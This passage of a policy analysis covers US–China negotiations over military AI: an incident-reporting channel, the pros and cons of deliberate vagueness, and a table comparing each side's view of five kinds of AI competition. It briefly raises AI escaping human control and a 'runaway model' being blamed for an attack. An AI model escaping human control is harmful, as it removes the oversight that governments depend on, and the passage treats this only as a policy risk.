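- Experts cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* would make nuclear systems off limits and require human control over the most consequential cyberattacks.

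The last of these would go beyond confidence-building because it would limit what each country could do. Abiri's proposal could too, if the governments made the requirements binding. He writes that an idea already adopted as American policy is an obstacle to the proposal, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that it would be hard to win support for it in Washington.

Voluntary measures can fail just when the two sides need them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. A government could also attack a network and then use the incident channel to falsely blame a runaway model. The other side would want evidence, such as records of what the model had done, but those records might reveal how the model worked. Sharing test methods carries a similar risk, because a test that finds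 dangerous abilities can help a rival develop them.

Yuyuan Tantian's idea of imposing consequences for failing to report might make the channel more reliable. It would also turn a voluntary measure into an obligation, and Washington has not publicly accepted one. If the penalty were heavy, officials might report every minor fault to protect themselves, making important warnings harder to notice.

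The governments could instead leave the terms vague on purpose. Liu thought that vagueness had suited both presidents in May, and it may have helped again in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi can both support human control of AI while leaving their generals to decide what it means. A vague commitment is better than nothing if it makes each government more cautious. The risk is that one government later accuses the other of breaking a promise that the other never thought it had made.

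Ambiguity is most useful in declarations that nobody has to carry out at short notice. It is a poor basis for an incident channel, because an officer with ten minutes to decide whether to warn Beijing needs to know which incidents require a warning, and an officer in Beijing needs to know what it means when no warning comes.

A suspension would also do more harm in some cases than in others. If Beijing broke off talks about definitions because of an arms sale to Taiwan, the two sides would lose time. It could be much more serious if Beijing stopped answering the incident channel, because a crisis over Taiwan is when an unexplained intrusion is most likely to look like the start of a war. Vague declarations would still stand after a suspension, but they would give officials little help.

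For that reason, the most useful early agreement might be a promise to keep the incident channel open when other talks stop. Beijing would have to give up one way of showing displeasure, and Washington would have to keep sharing information with a government it was threatening with sanctions or worse. Neither would have to change its position on Taiwan, chips or the meaning of strategic stability. This promise and a short list of reportable incidents would fit Lonergan's approach, and the presidents could leave their larger formula vague.

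### Five kinds of AI competition

The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of AI competition, using official statements where they exist. Its verdicts on finding missiles and submarines rest mostly on writing by experts in the two countries, because neither government has made the subject a public part of the AI talks.

| Kind of competition | American verdict | Chinese verdict | Does agreement look possible? |
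|---|---|---|---|
| Giving AI more control over military decisions | Dangerous for nuclear use and major operations | Dangerous if AI escapes human control | Yes. Both published the 2024 statement on nuclear use. Bessent reports a wider understanding, but Beijing has not confirmed its military terms |
| Using AI to find missiles and submarines | Ordinary intelligence work, unless China does it to American submarines | Destabilizing if it threatens China's ability to retaliate | Unlikely. Neither side could easily check, and Washington wants the same tools for Russia and North Korea |
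| Using AI for cyberattacks | Dangerous, with particular concern about Chinese models | Dangerous, especially against nuclear command networks | Partly. Warnings and a ban on attacking nuclear command look possible; limits on spying do not |
| Releasing powerful models quickly | Testing helps, but Trump wants few guardrails | Risky if developers could lose control | Partly. The two could share test methods and report incidents, but binding limits look unlikely |
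| Seeking a lead in frontier AI and restricting a rival's access to chips | The lead protects the United States, and the restrictions are defensive | A lead is acceptable, but denying technology is destabilizing | Unlikely, except for limited concessions in a trade deal |
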